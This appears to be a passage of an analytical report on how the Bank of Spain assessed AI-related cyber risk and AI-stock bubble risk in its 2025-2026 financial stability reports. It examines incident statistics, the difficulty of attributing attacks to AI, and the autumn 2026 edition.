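The survey is still useful as a baseline. If the bank asks the same question in the same way, later rounds can show whether Mythos and the models that followed it changed the minds of risk managers at Spanish banks.

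### The incident record for 2025

Financial firms reported 92 significant technology incidents to the Bank of Spain in 2025. The firms include the large banks that the ECB supervises, smaller banks, payment institutions and electronic money institutions. Only nine of the incidents, just under 10%, were classed as malicious. That is close to the share of cyber incidents in the EU's first annual overview. External events and system failures were the most common types.

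All 92 fall under operational risk, which Funcas (2026) defines as the possibility of losses from failures in processes, systems or people, or from outside events. Its definition includes fraud and legal risk as well as cyber risk.

The record shows much less about attacks that use AI, because it covers the year before Mythos and the bank did not report whether the attackers had used AI in any of the nine malicious cases. They may have, since some models could already write exploits before April 2026.

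DORA also requires firms to report only incidents that meet certain criteria and thresholds. If AI tripled the number of attempted attacks and banks stopped all the additional ones, the count of reported incidents would not change. The count also leaves out intruders nobody has noticed yet, who may be the most dangerous.

A trend is also hard to detect with only about nine incidents a year. If the underlying rate stayed at nine and the incidents were independent, the count would fall between 4 and 15 in about 95% of years. A count of 13 for 2026 would be weak evidence that attacks had increased. A count of 18 would be hard to explain by chance, but the cause might still be the war or better reporting rather than AI. Real counts vary more than this because one attack on a shared supplier can affect many banks at once.

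The number of incidents does not measure the damage they cause. Nine attacks that each take a website offline for an hour are less serious than one that stops a payment processor for a week. To judge the Bank of Spain's warning, supervisors would also need to know how long each incident lasted, how many firms it affected and whether it came through a shared supplier.

### Recognising AI in a real attack

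A clear rise in malicious incidents after May 2026 would support Box 5.3 only if investigators also established that the attackers used AI and what they used it for.

The best evidence that an attacker used an AI model would be an AI company's records of a customer making requests that match the attack, or instructions to the model that police find on the attacker's computer. Other signs are much weaker. An attack within hours of a patch may involve a model, or the attackers may already have known about the flaw. A well-written fraudulent email is very weak evidence, since a competent criminal can write one without help.

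How the attacker used AI also matters. A criminal who uses AI to imitate an executive's voice and talk an employee into making a transfer has attacked a bank with AI, but has not exploited a software vulnerability. A hundred confirmed cases of this kind would be a serious fraud problem, but they would not show that AI had shortened the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Evidence for the Bank of Spain's argument would have to come from cases in which a model found a flaw or wrote the exploit.

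Such cases will probably become harder to confirm. Anthropic and OpenAI can look for suspicious requests on their own systems, but Z.ai cannot see what somebody does with a copy of GLM-5.3 on a private computer. As criminals switch to open-weight models, the number of confirmed cases could fall even as they use AI more.

The official warnings since May warn of risk rather than record attacks. The ESRB's press release of 7 July, which the Bank of Spain translated into Spanish (JERS, 2026, using the board's Spanish acronym), describes how advanced models can affect the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. The ESRB was judging future danger when it raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk to "severe". In the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, the ECB goes a little further, saying that "rising cyber threats" and heavy reliance on a few outside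 providers together amplify operational risk. The ECB also published a special feature on the connection between AI and cyber risk, "Decoding the cyber-AI nexus".

Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox showed that a model anyone can download can build a complete attack on a current browser, but it too could not measure how many criminals have tried this. The experiment is still reason enough for a bank to patch quickly, because a bank that waits until investigators have confirmed a series of AI attacks on banks would be starting late.

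### Cyber attacks and AI share prices

In the Bank of Spain's reports, "AI risk" can refer to cyberattacks or to AI companies' share prices, and the press often uses the term without making clear which it means. The spring report discusses share prices in Section 5.2, among the market risks, and cyberattacks in Section 5.4 and Box 5.3.

Share prices were high relative to earnings, particularly in the United States. The bank feared that investors in AI companies were counting on productivity gains that might be smaller than expected or never come, in which case the shares could fall sharply. New competitors could also hurt these companies. The war could make semiconductors scarcer and energy more expensive, and AI needs a lot of both.

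Cyber attacks become more dangerous if AI works well, whereas AI companies' shares are most at risk if it disappoints. If progress stopped, investors would lose money and attackers would be limited to the models they already have.

The risks also affect banks differently. A fall in share prices causes losses and makes borrowing more expensive, while an attack can stop even a solvent bank from operating.

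The Bank of Spain described one connection between AI's effect on the software market and banks' security. AI tools that make software cheaper to develop have already pushed down the share prices of companies that sell software as a service, meaning over the internet by subscription. Some of the financial sector's traditional technology suppliers could disappear as a result. A bank that was slow to replace such a supplier could face new operational risks, for example because nobody was patching its old software any more. AI would then have weakened the bank's security even if no attacker had used it.

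### The autumn editions

The bank had also listed cyber risks separately from shocks to technology and AI companies before Anthropic announced Mythos. The risk chapter of its previous *Financial Stability Report* (Banco de España, 2025) put cyber risks among the emerging risks and those shocks among the market risks. Pérez Cid presented that report on 13 November 2025, almost five months before Anthropic's announcement (*Informe de Estabilidad Financiera de otoño 2025*, 2025).

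In spring 2026 the bank left both in the same groups. It widened the heading "Cyber risks" to include other operational risks from information and communication technology, including failures without an attacker. Mythos prompted the bank to write Box 5.3, but not to move cyber risk to a more prominent group.

The bank published its next edition on 3 December 2026. According to La Crónica del Henares' *Banco de España* (2026), the bank reached the same basic conclusion as in spring, that households, companies and banks were in a relatively favourable position but the risks remained high. The newspaper lists four connected risks: energy, AI, the rising cost of public debt and weak public finances.

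AI in this list means a possible investment bubble. In the bank's example, losses on AI investments make borrowing more expensive around the world, which then puts pressure on the public debt of some countries. Europa Press' *Banco de España avisa de que geopolítica, IA y deuda pueden desatar* (2026) also groups AI with geopolitics and debt. A reader who remembered the May warning could easily mistake this for a second warning about Mythos. The prominence of AI in these headlines is therefore not evidence that the bank had become more or less worried about cyber attacks.

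The bank still addressed cyber risk in the same edition. It warned about a quantum-related disruption at a critical provider, applying its earlier reasoning about shared suppliers to a different technology.

According to La Crónica del Henares, the autumn edition also put banks' solvency ratio, which compares their capital with their risks, at 14.1%, and found that they would withstand a worse war with oil at $221 a barrel. These results are reassuring about bad loans and falling markets, because capital absorbs losses, but they show little about how banks would cope with an attack on their payment systems.
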